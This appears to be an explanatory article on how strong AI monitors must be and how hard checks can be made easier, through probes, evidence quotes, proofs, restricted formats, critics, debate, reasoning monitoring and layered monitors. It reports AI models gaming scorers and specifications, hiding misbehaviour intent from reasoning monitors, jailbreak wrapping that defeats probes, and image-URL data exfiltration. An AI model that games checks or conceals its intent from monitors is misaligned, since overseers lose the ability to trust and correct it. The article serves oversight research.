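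Letting the smaller gpt-oss model reason at length raised its balanced F1, a score that penalizes a checker for approving everything, from 59.7 to 70.9, but taking a majority vote among as many as 16 quick judgments hardly helped. An operator considering a larger monitor should therefore first try letting the small one reason longer, though this uses up some of the savings from choosing a smaller model.

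Results for code are similar. In *Aletheia*, Venkatkrishna, Paul and Gurevych (2026) trained models of three sizes to choose the only correct program from two to five written for the same task, without running them. Guessing would succeed about 32% of the time. In the training examples, which came from weak models, the wrong programs passed at most half of the tests. The researchers then made the task harder in three ways.

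| Test | 1.5 billion | 7 billion | 14 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similar to the training examples | 49.6% | 74.8% | 88.0% |
| Programs by stronger models | 46.1% | 67.3% | 83.7% |
| Wrong programs that pass 70–90% of tests | 40.7% | 53.1% | 66.8% |
| Edits meant to mislead the checker | 41.0% | 65.0% | 83.7% |

The largest checker's score fell by about four points when the producers were stronger and by 21 when the programs were nearly right. So the strength of the producer seems to matter less than how subtle its mistakes are. The two are probably connected in practice, because a strong producer's remaining mistakes are likely to be subtle.

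Training the checkers to reason at length made a large difference here too. The 7-billion-parameter checker, trained with up to 16,384 tokens of reasoning, slightly outscored a 14-billion-parameter one trained with up to 4,096. Like the results from OpenAI's code reviewer on a small budget, these results are encouraging for catching ordinary mistakes. However, the checkers could rely on exactly one program being correct, so they only had to find the best candidate, whereas a monitor that reads a single program can't assume that program is correct.

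### A larger monitor that still misses the cheating

Wang, Joshi and colleagues (2025), in *Is It Thinking or Cheating?*, trained small models on maths problems with a loophole that let them earn full marks without solving anything. In one version, the correct answer appeared at the start of the question, disguised as a problem number. In another, the scoring program accepted any negative number. The models learned to use both loopholes while writing reasoning that looked sound. For example, one model's reasoning led to 22, but it gave −22 as its answer.

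The researchers tested Qwen2.5 monitors with 7, 14 and 72 billion parameters, which read each producer's reasoning and looked for cheating. Larger monitors did better in every setting, but the largest was not much better than the middle one despite being five times its size. Stronger producers were harder to catch because their written reasoning was more convincing.

These producers were much smaller than the largest monitor, whereas a monitor is usually weaker than the model it checks. A larger monitor helped so little probably because the reasoning contained little evidence of cheating. The monitor's instructions included the question and the response but not the scoring rule. Anyone who knew that the scorer accepted negative numbers could have written a very simple program to look for unexpected minus signs.

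Wang and colleagues had more success with a method that doesn't depend on whether the reasoning looks honest. They cut the reasoning off at various points and made the producer answer immediately. A producer that is solving the problem needs most of its reasoning to get the answer, while one that is cheating can often score well almost from the start. In one maths experiment, this method reached an F1 score near 1, against about 0.7 for the monitor. On code, the method scored about 0.6 and the monitor below 0.1. The operator must be able to rerun the producer many times, and needs a version from before the cheating began in order to set the threshold for flagging it.

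### One detector on several harms

Most studies use a different monitor for each harm, which makes it hard to tell whether one harm is easier to catch than another. *Just Ask Jev* (Guo, Deng and colleagues, September 2026) applied a single detector, a commercial decision model called Jev, to 44 benchmarks for ten kinds of failure. Jev's median AUROC was 0.886 on the 31 benchmarks where the researchers could ask a standard yes-or-no question. Six of those benchmarks were about hallucination.

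The table shows published results that correspond to the five harms. None of the benchmarks tests for planted backdoors or manipulative persuasion.

| Harm | Benchmark | AUROC without the reference | AUROC with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| False claims | SycophancyEval (answers) | 0.54 | 0.94, given the true answer |
| Compliance with harmful requests | StrongREJECT, labelled by people | 0.97 | – |
| Planted backdoors | None | – | – |
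| Manipulative persuasion | None | – | – |
| Leaked data | PrivacyLens | 0.79 | 0.95, given a list of the secrets |

SycophancyEval, in the first row, is supposed to catch assistants that give in to a user's mistaken suggestion, but Guo and colleagues found that its labels record only whether the answer was wrong. They asked Jev whether the assistant gave in, so it might have done better than 0.54 if they had asked whether the answer was true. PrivacyLens counts only leaks of secrets on the list, which explains the improvement on that benchmark.

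Even so, the results suggest that an operator should put more effort into giving the monitor information that nearly settles the matter than into wording its question. Choosing the best of many carefully worded questions raised the median AUROC by only 0.006. Providing the list of secrets helped much more, and an operator often has such a list. Other context that a monitor might ordinarily have, such as the producer's instructions, clearly helped on only one of seven benchmarks.

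Jev was also cheap: one pass over the 19 benchmarks that normally use a paid language model as judge cost $0.30, compared with $18.96 for the judges. However, the producers had only two to seven billion parameters, and Jev's developer lists adversarial content as one of Jev's weaknesses. Jev's scores therefore don't show how well it would check a strong producer that was concealing something.

### Probes and the size of the model they read

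A probe reads a model's activations, so the relevant size is that model's. For *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (October 2026), Wu and Wei trained probes on 20 models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. To stop the probes from relying on alarming words, they built pairs of examples that differ only in the words that decide the label. One pair has a harmful request about which printer produces passable twenty-pound notes and a harmless one about stage money.

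They define a probe's error as 1 − AUROC, so guessing gives 0.5. With plenty of labelled examples, the error falls to a floor that depends on the size of the model:

E(N) = A × N^(−α)

Here N is the number of parameters in billions, and A and α depend on the task and the family of models. For telling true statements from false ones with the Qwen2.5 models, A is 0.147 and α is 0.216, so each doubling in size lowers the floor by about 14%. With D labelled examples, the error is approximately

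E(N, D) = E(N) + (0.5 − E(N)) × B / (B + D√N)

where B is about 3,400 for the same task and models. For a model with eight billion parameters, the formula gives an AUROC of 0.68 with 1,000 labels, 0.86 with 10,000 and 0.90 with 100,000. After that, more labels hardly help. For a model with 72 billion parameters, 1,000 labels are enough for 0.82.

The next table shows how many labels the probes actually needed to reach an AUROC of 0.90.

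| Task | 7 billion | 14 billion | 72 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain harmful requests | 920 | 460 | 120 |
| False statements | Not reached | 17,000 | 2,900 |
| Harmful requests inside a jailbreak | Not reached | 96,000 | 20,000 |

Wu and Wei made the jailbreak examples by putting the plain requests inside text designed to get past a model's refusals. For the largest model, this increased the number of labels needed about 170-fold. Karne's guards had similar trouble with reworded requests.

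Larger producers are easier to read with a probe. This is compatible with the finding that stronger producers are harder to catch cheating, because the two studies tested different things. Wu and Wei's models were reading text supplied by someone else, and larger models probably represent the difference between harmful and harmless text more clearly. The models that cheated had learned to write their own misleading reasoning. The scaling laws therefore don't show that a larger model's own deception will be easier to detect.

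The laws are useful for planning an upgrade. When fitted to a family's smaller models, they predicted the next larger model's error to within 0.02 in 72% of cases. In 45 cases, either more labels or a larger model would have reached a target, and one was clearly cheaper. The laws correctly predicted the cheaper option in 33 of them. The operator still has to measure recall at its chosen false positive rate.

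### Testing three sizes

An operator can find out how strong its own monitor must be by testing three models from the same family, each about four times the size of the last. All three should get the same instructions, information and time to reason. Comparing models from different families would confuse the effect of size with that of training, as the gpt-oss and Qwen3 results show.

The operator sets each monitor's threshold so that all of them have the same false positive rate on harmless outputs, then plots recall against monitor size. The operator also reruns the middle monitor with any extra information that monitor could realistically receive. The results might look like this invented example, in which every monitor has a false positive rate of 1%.

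| Harm | 3 billion | 12 billion | 48 billion | 12 billion, with more information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong dates in a summary, source included | 88% | 90% | 91% | – |
| Harmful requests in polite wording | 35% | 52% | 68% | 54% |
| Private details sent to the wrong colleague | 40% | 43% | 45% | 81% |
| Planted backdoors | 2% | 2% | 3% | 3% |

The smallest monitor is nearly as good as the largest at catching wrong dates, so there is little reason to pay for a larger one. For polite harmful requests, recall rises by about 16 points with each step in size, so a larger monitor would probably help. The operator should compare its cost with that of retraining a small one, since in Karne's study a retrained guard with eight billion parameters did better than a general one with 120 billion.

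When a monitor checks for private details, its size makes little difference, but telling it who will receive the message nearly doubles its recall. The operator should supply that information and keep the smaller model.

The backdoor results are harder to interpret because all three monitors are barely better than flagging at random, which would give a recall of 1%. Using a larger monitor may not help at all, or it may help only above a level of ability that none of the three reaches. Before giving up on larger monitors, the operator can have the strongest model it can afford read 50 of the programs. If that model also misses nearly all the backdoors, the operator needs another method, such as running the code.

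Small differences in such a table may be due to chance. With 200 harmful outputs and a recall of 60%, the margin of error is about seven points either way, so the differences of one to five points in the first and third rows don't show that larger monitors do better. Comparing the monitors output by output would give a somewhat more precise answer.

If recall drops from, say, 90% to 80% when the operator measures it again after upgrading the producer, the monitor is already falling behind, and the next upgrade may widen the gap.

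## Making a hard check easier

If a small monitor fails and a larger one does little better, the operator can change what the monitor has to check. The producer can supply evidence for its work or write in a form that limits the possible harm, and another model can search the work for flaws. Each of these methods takes extra computation or restricts the producer, but may still be less of a burden than running a monitor as capable as the producer.

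### Asking for evidence

The simplest change is to make the producer attach a witness, or checkable evidence, to each claim. Suppose an AI summarizes a 300-page inspection report and claims that a bridge can carry full traffic. If it has to add the exact words it relied on and the page number, a program can confirm that those words are in the report. The monitor then compares the claim with the quote instead of reading 300 pages. If the evidence is spread over several pages, the producer can quote each relevant passage, which helps small checkers that read only a piece at a time.

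But the producer chooses which quotations support its summary, and a quotation can be accurate but misleading. For example, it could quote "the deck can carry full traffic" and omit the rest of the sentence, "once the contractor has replaced the bearings". A monitor that reads the surrounding paragraph will catch this, but it will miss a qualification fifty pages later. Checking the quotations also doesn't show what the summary leaves out.

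For code, the producer can supply a test that fails on the old version and passes on the new one. A program can run the test on both versions, and those results are decent evidence that the change did what the test describes. However, a producer that planted a backdoor won't write a test that exposes it.

### Machine-checked proofs

A formal proof can cover every input, and a program called a proof checker can confirm each step. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, argues that it doesn't matter if a language model writes nonsense, because the checker rejects every invalid proof and the model has to try again. The checker is a small amount of code that people have verified, so it is practically impossible to get an invalid proof past it. It therefore protects against adversarial producers as well as careless ones, which very few monitors do.

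Writing the proofs used to be the obstacle. Verifying seL4, a small operating system kernel, took experts about 20 person-years. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (October 2026) reported that Claude, in a collaboration with the company Theorem, had proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries. Claude also found bugs that people had missed for years, and had to fix some of them before it could complete a proof.

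The libraries belong to OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that looks for crashes by feeding programs enormous numbers of partly random inputs. Each test has an entry point, a short program that passes the input to the library. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) describes Claude's proofs that 239 of these programs exit normally on any input under 64 megabytes, without a crash, a memory error or a failed assertion (a condition the programmer wrote into the code). The number of possible inputs has more than 150 million digits, so testing could never cover them all. A crash on any one of them would have made the proof impossible.

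The proofs are about the compiled code that computers run, so they don't rely on the compiler having translated the source correctly. They do rely on a mathematical model of a RISC-V processor and of Linux, and a real computer may behave differently. They also apply only to those entry points, so another program could use the same library in a way the proofs don't cover.

A proof can be far too long for a person to read and still be easy to trust. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) describes how Claude wrote 13 million lines in the proof language Lean over 11 days, proving 29,500 intermediate theorems. Andrew Wiles's original proof was 129 pages long, and mathematicians took months to check it. A reader who trusts Lean's checker only has to understand the statement of the theorem, which fits on one line, and the definitions it uses.

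Models can now write such proofs for difficult software too. In *Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification*, Kan, Kan and Ertel (2026) had Claude Opus 4.7 prove all 4,257 lemmas (intermediate results) in the core of Iris, a framework for reasoning about programs that do several things at once. Earlier systems had proved between about 12% and 48% of the theorems they attempted, mostly on easier material. The model had up to 30 attempts at each lemma and received the checker's error message after each failure. The existing human proofs may have been in its training data, but a proof recalled from memory is still valid.

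### Judging the specification

A proof that a program never crashes doesn't rule out a backdoor, because a login routine can accept an attacker's secret phrase without crashing. To rule out the backdoor, somebody has to write a specification, which states what the routine must guarantee, for instance that it lets a user in only if the password matches the stored record. The proof checker can confirm that the program meets the specification, but not that the specification is what the user needs.

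Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code*, give the example of a function that looks for a number x in a list. It returns the position of x, counting from 0, or the length of the list if x isn't there. The specification has three parts:

1. The result is between 0 and the length of the list.
2. If the result is less than the length, x is at that position.
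3. x is not at any earlier position.

With only the first part, a function that always returns 0 passes. With the first two, a function that always returns the length of the list, meaning "not found", passes because the second part then requires nothing. The third part rules this function out, since x might be at one of the earlier positions.

A producer can exploit such gaps deliberately. Ma and colleagues trained models to write programs together with their proofs, and describe three ways to cheat. A model can weaken the specification, narrow the range of inputs it covers, or insert an assumption that the verifier accepts without proof. To prevent this, the researchers fixed the specification in advance, compared it with the one in the submitted program, and searched for unproved assumptions. A program that passed only by cheating scored lower than one with an incomplete proof and no cheating.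 Kan and colleagues similarly block unfinished proofs and check that the model hasn't dropped or altered any lemma.

A small program can do all of these checks, but it can't judge whether the original specification is right. In SWE-Proof, a benchmark built from real changes to Python projects, the specifications have a median length of 117 lines and describe a simplified model of the code, not the project itself. After training, Ma and colleagues' system proved 100% of the programs in the test set. When it also had to supply the change to the project, only 72.5% of those changes passed the project's own tests, so the real code could evidently still be wrong in many cases despite the proofs.

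Writing down everything a password reset should do is no easier for a proof than for a set of tests, so proving a narrow guarantee is more practical. An operator can require that a program never reads files outside one folder or never opens a network connection, without describing what the program is for.

### Restricting what the producer can write

An operator can often get a narrow guarantee without proof by restricting the producer to a format that can't express the harmful version. Websites that publish readers' comments do this. HTML, the language of web pages, can include scripts that run in a visitor's browser, and attackers know many ways to disguise them. A site can accept simple markup, in which asterisks make a word bold, and display everything else as plain text, instead of searching raw HTML for scripts. If a commenter types a script, visitors see its text and their browsers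 don't run it.

An AI system's output can follow a much stricter form. Suppose a booking assistant may only fill in a seat, a date and one of 20 approved messages, while the booking system adds the number of seats left. The assistant then can't invent a shortage. People can read all 20 messages in advance and judge each one, instead of having to show that none of the endless possible replies is harmful. The form also limits leaks, because a choice among 20 messages carries at most about 4.3 bits. Leaking a 256-bit key through that choice would take at least 60 replies.

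The permitted form has to be safe, though, and a small convenience can make it unsafe. If the markup allows images from any address, an attacker can trick an assistant into adding an image whose address includes a customer's phone number. When the reader's browser loads the image, it sends the number to the attacker's server. Approved outputs can also do harm when the assistant chooses them badly. An assistant limited to 20 approved messages can still send the one about the premium plan mostly to lonely customers.

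The larger drawback of limiting an AI to a list of options is that it becomes less useful, because nobody can write a novel or most programs by choosing from a list. With code, the operator can still require a plain style and existing, well-reviewed libraries for tasks like handling passwords. The monitor then has less new code to read and can more easily notice anything unusual.

### Confirming a flaw that a critic reports

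When the output can't be restricted that far, a second AI, the critic, can search it for flaws. For example, the critic might read a program and report that anyone who enters a 65-character user name gets in without a password. The monitor can then check the report by entering such a name.

The critic and monitor together can catch only the flaws that the critic finds. If the critic finds 60% of the flaws and the monitor confirms 95% of those, together they catch 57%. A perfect monitor would raise that to 60%, while a perfect critic would raise it to 95%. An operator who can afford to improve only one of the two models will therefore usually gain more by improving the critic.

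Critics help people find flaws. The OpenAI critics described earlier caught more inserted bugs than experienced programmers did. In 2022 William Saunders and colleagues, also at OpenAI, reported that people found about 50% more flaws in summaries when they could read a model's criticisms. The researchers also found signs that models recognise some flaws without putting them into words. A critic's overall rating of an output may therefore be worth recording even if the critic names no specific flaw.

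A critic can also report flaws that don't exist, so the monitor should require each report to include an input that makes the program fail. It will then reject some correct reports that lack one. If the critic reports nothing, it may have missed a flaw because it has the same blind spots as the producer, especially if both are the same model. The operator can estimate how often the critic misses flaws by planting some.

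### Debate

Debate, which Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed in 2018, lets the producer's side reply. Two models argue for opposite answers, a weaker judge picks the winner, and training rewards that model. The hope is that a false claim is harder to defend than to refute.

Suppose one model argues that a bridge will be safe for another twenty years. Its opponent cites an inspection that found cracks in two supports. The first model replies that a contractor has repaired them, and the opponent quotes the repair record, which is dated a year before the inspection. A judge who knows nothing about bridges can tell from the dates that the record doesn't show these cracks were repaired.

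The theoretical case for debate comes from complexity theory. PSPACE is the class of yes-or-no problems that a program can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. It contains everything in NP and coNP, and most theorists think it contains much more. A typical problem is whether the first player can force a win in a board game that must end within a limited number of moves. The answer is yes if the first player has an opening move such that, whatever the reply, they have a good second move, and so on to the end.

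If the game lasts 40 moves with 10 options each time, there are 10^40 ways to play it. Even a complete winning strategy for the first player has to cover 10^20 sequences of replies, far too many for a judge to check. But in a debate, the two debaters play a single game against each other, and the judge only has to check that the moves are legal and see who won. If both play perfectly, the first player wins exactly when the answer is "yes".

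With optimal play, the same approach lets a judge limited to polynomial time settle every problem in PSPACE. A judge who hears only a single argument from one side can settle only problems in NP.

The result assumes optimal play, but finding the best move may take far more computation than any real model has. It also assumes that the judge answers the final small question correctly and that the two debaters are opponents, though two copies of one model might cooperate. Outside mathematics, a disagreement may not come down to anything as simple as a legal move or a date.

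Beth Barnes and Christiano described another difficulty in 2020, after experiments with human debaters. A dishonest debater can present a long argument in which every step looks plausible, and the honest debater may know that the conclusion is wrong without being able to find the mistake. If one step in 1,000 is faulty and the honest debater has to guess which, it has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being right. Jonah Brown-Cohen, Irving and Georgios Piliouras have since designed versions of debate in which the honest side needs much less computation. These versions add assumptions, for instance that the conclusion doesn't depend on tiny changes in how likely each step is.

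Experiments with weak judges have been encouraging mainly when the judge lacks information. In 2024 Akbir Khan and colleagues asked judges to choose between two answers to a question about a story the judges couldn't read. The debaters could read it, and a program marked which of their quotations were genuine. Model judges were right 76% of the time after a debate and 48% without help. For human judges, the figures were 88% and 60%.

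Zachary Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested debate on a wider range of questions the same year. Debate worked better than a single adviser assigned to argue for an answer that was sometimes wrong. It also worked better than having the judge answer alone when the judge couldn't read the relevant text. On questions where the judge had the same information as the debaters, such as mathematics, the results were mixed.

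Much of the benefit may therefore come from the quotations, which an operator can get more easily by requiring the producer to cite its sources. In the Elo study, oversight by debate succeeded only about half the time across a gap of 400 points, which is another reason for caution. These experiments used models that are now old, and stronger debaters could either expose more errors or mislead weak judges more skilfully. Debate also requires two capable models for every check, so it suits a few disputed cases better than routine outputs.

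### Reading the producer's reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer. If a coding agent's reasoning includes a plan to rewrite the scoring function so that every answer passes, the monitor can read the plan in plain words and hardly needs to understand the code. This reasoning is therefore one of the most useful things an operator can give a small monitor. In the used-car experiment, access to the seller's reasoning was enough for a monitor with two billion parameters to detect that the seller was hiding a fault.

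However, a producer may stop writing down its intent to misbehave. OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025) reported that penalising a model's "bad thoughts" did not stop most of its misbehaviour and taught it to hide its intent.

A mistake at Google produced similar evidence. In a small training run that wasn't part of any released model, Google applied a penalty for taking shortcuts to the model's written reasoning as well as its answers. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted by Cheng (2026) in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, says that open discussion of shortcuts, as measured by words related to hacking, fell by 61%. But signs of shortcuts in the solutions rose by 26%, and the share of shortcuts that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

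Suppose the model took 1,000 shortcuts at the beginning and, in line with those signs, 1,260 at the end. The number not mentioned in its reasoning would have increased from 112 to about 459, roughly fourfold. If a monitor caught every mentioned shortcut and no others, its recall would have fallen from 89% to 64%. Someone who only counted its flags would have seen them fall from 888 to about 801 and might have thought that the model had improved.

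In a comparable run where the penalty didn't apply to the reasoning, the model mentioned its shortcuts about as often at the end as at the beginning. This suggests that the penalty caused the change, though we can't tell from two small runs how large the effect would be elsewhere.

An operator should therefore read the reasoning without training the producer to make it look better. This can be difficult, because a developer who finds misbehaviour in the reasoning naturally wants to train it away. It is safer to find and fix the cause, such as a scorer that the model can cheat.

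Reasoning can become less informative even without such a penalty. According to *Astra is hard to monitor*, OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning reveals less about its misbehaviour than earlier models' did, although monitors that also see the model's actions still work reliably. *Innocent-looking AI reasoning can make bad behavior harder to catch* (Brodsky, 2026) reports research suggesting that monitoring can fail when the reasoning is the main clue. Innocent reasoning is only weak evidence that there is no problem, even though incriminating reasoning is good evidence of one.

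### Checking in layers

The remaining option is to use the small monitor only to decide what a stronger one should read. OpenAI described a system of this kind for its own internal traffic in October 2026. It has four automated layers:

- Layer 0 consists of probes on the model's activations. They inspect every token the model generates and pass on anything concerning, as *Rogue AI agents* explains.
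- Layer 1 is a model that reviews what the probes pass on.
- Layer 2 is an agent that investigates the case.
- Layer 3 is a further automated investigation, after which people decide how to respond.

To see how much layering monitors can save, suppose a company has ten million outputs to check, of which one in 10,000 is harmful. A small monitor has a recall of 90% and a false positive rate of 2%, and costs a hundredth of a cent per output. A large one has a recall of 95% and a false positive rate of 1%, and costs one cent per output. In the last column, the large monitor checks only the outputs the small one flags. If their errors are independent, their combined recall is 0.90 × 0.95, or 85.5%.

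| | Small monitor alone | Large monitor alone | Small, then large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful outputs caught, of 1,000 | 900 | 950 | 855 |
| False alarms | 199,980 | 99,990 | 2,000 |
| Precision | 0.45% | 0.94% | 30% |
| Cost | $1,000 | $100,000 | $3,009 |

The two layers miss 95 more harmful outputs than the large monitor alone, but they cost about 97% less and raise about 98% fewer false alarms. At five minutes per flag, people could review the remaining flags in about 240 hours instead of 8,400.

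The first layer should flag liberally because later layers can't catch what it misses. If a lower threshold gives the small monitor a recall of 98% and a false positive rate of 10%, combined recall rises to 93.1%, nearly that of the large monitor alone. The cost rises to about $11,000, and about 10,000 false alarms remain. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much harm the additional 76 outputs caught would have done.

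Real monitors rarely make independent errors, as Karne's overlapping guards showed. But when both layers have to flag an output, a miss by both is no worse than a miss by one, because the second layer can't recover an output that the first has let through. In the example, combined recall would be between 85% and 90% however the misses overlapped.

Shared false alarms matter much more. If the same harmless crime stories and security manuals trigger both monitors, the large one could repeat up to 99,990 of the small one's false alarms instead of 2,000, and precision would fall back below 1%. The second layer should therefore differ from the first in more than size, perhaps by running the code, looking up the source or reading the rest of the conversation.

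The operator can also check whether the first layer is failing by sending the large monitor a random sample of what the small one lets through. In the example, the small monitor leaves 100 harmful outputs among the 9.8 million it doesn't flag. A 1% sample would contain about one harmful output on average, and the large monitor would raise about 980 false alarms. But if the first layer were missing a new kind of misbehaviour that occurred once in every 1,000 outputs, the same sample would contain about 98 cases. The large monitor would flag about 93 of them, probably enough for a reviewer to notice the pattern.
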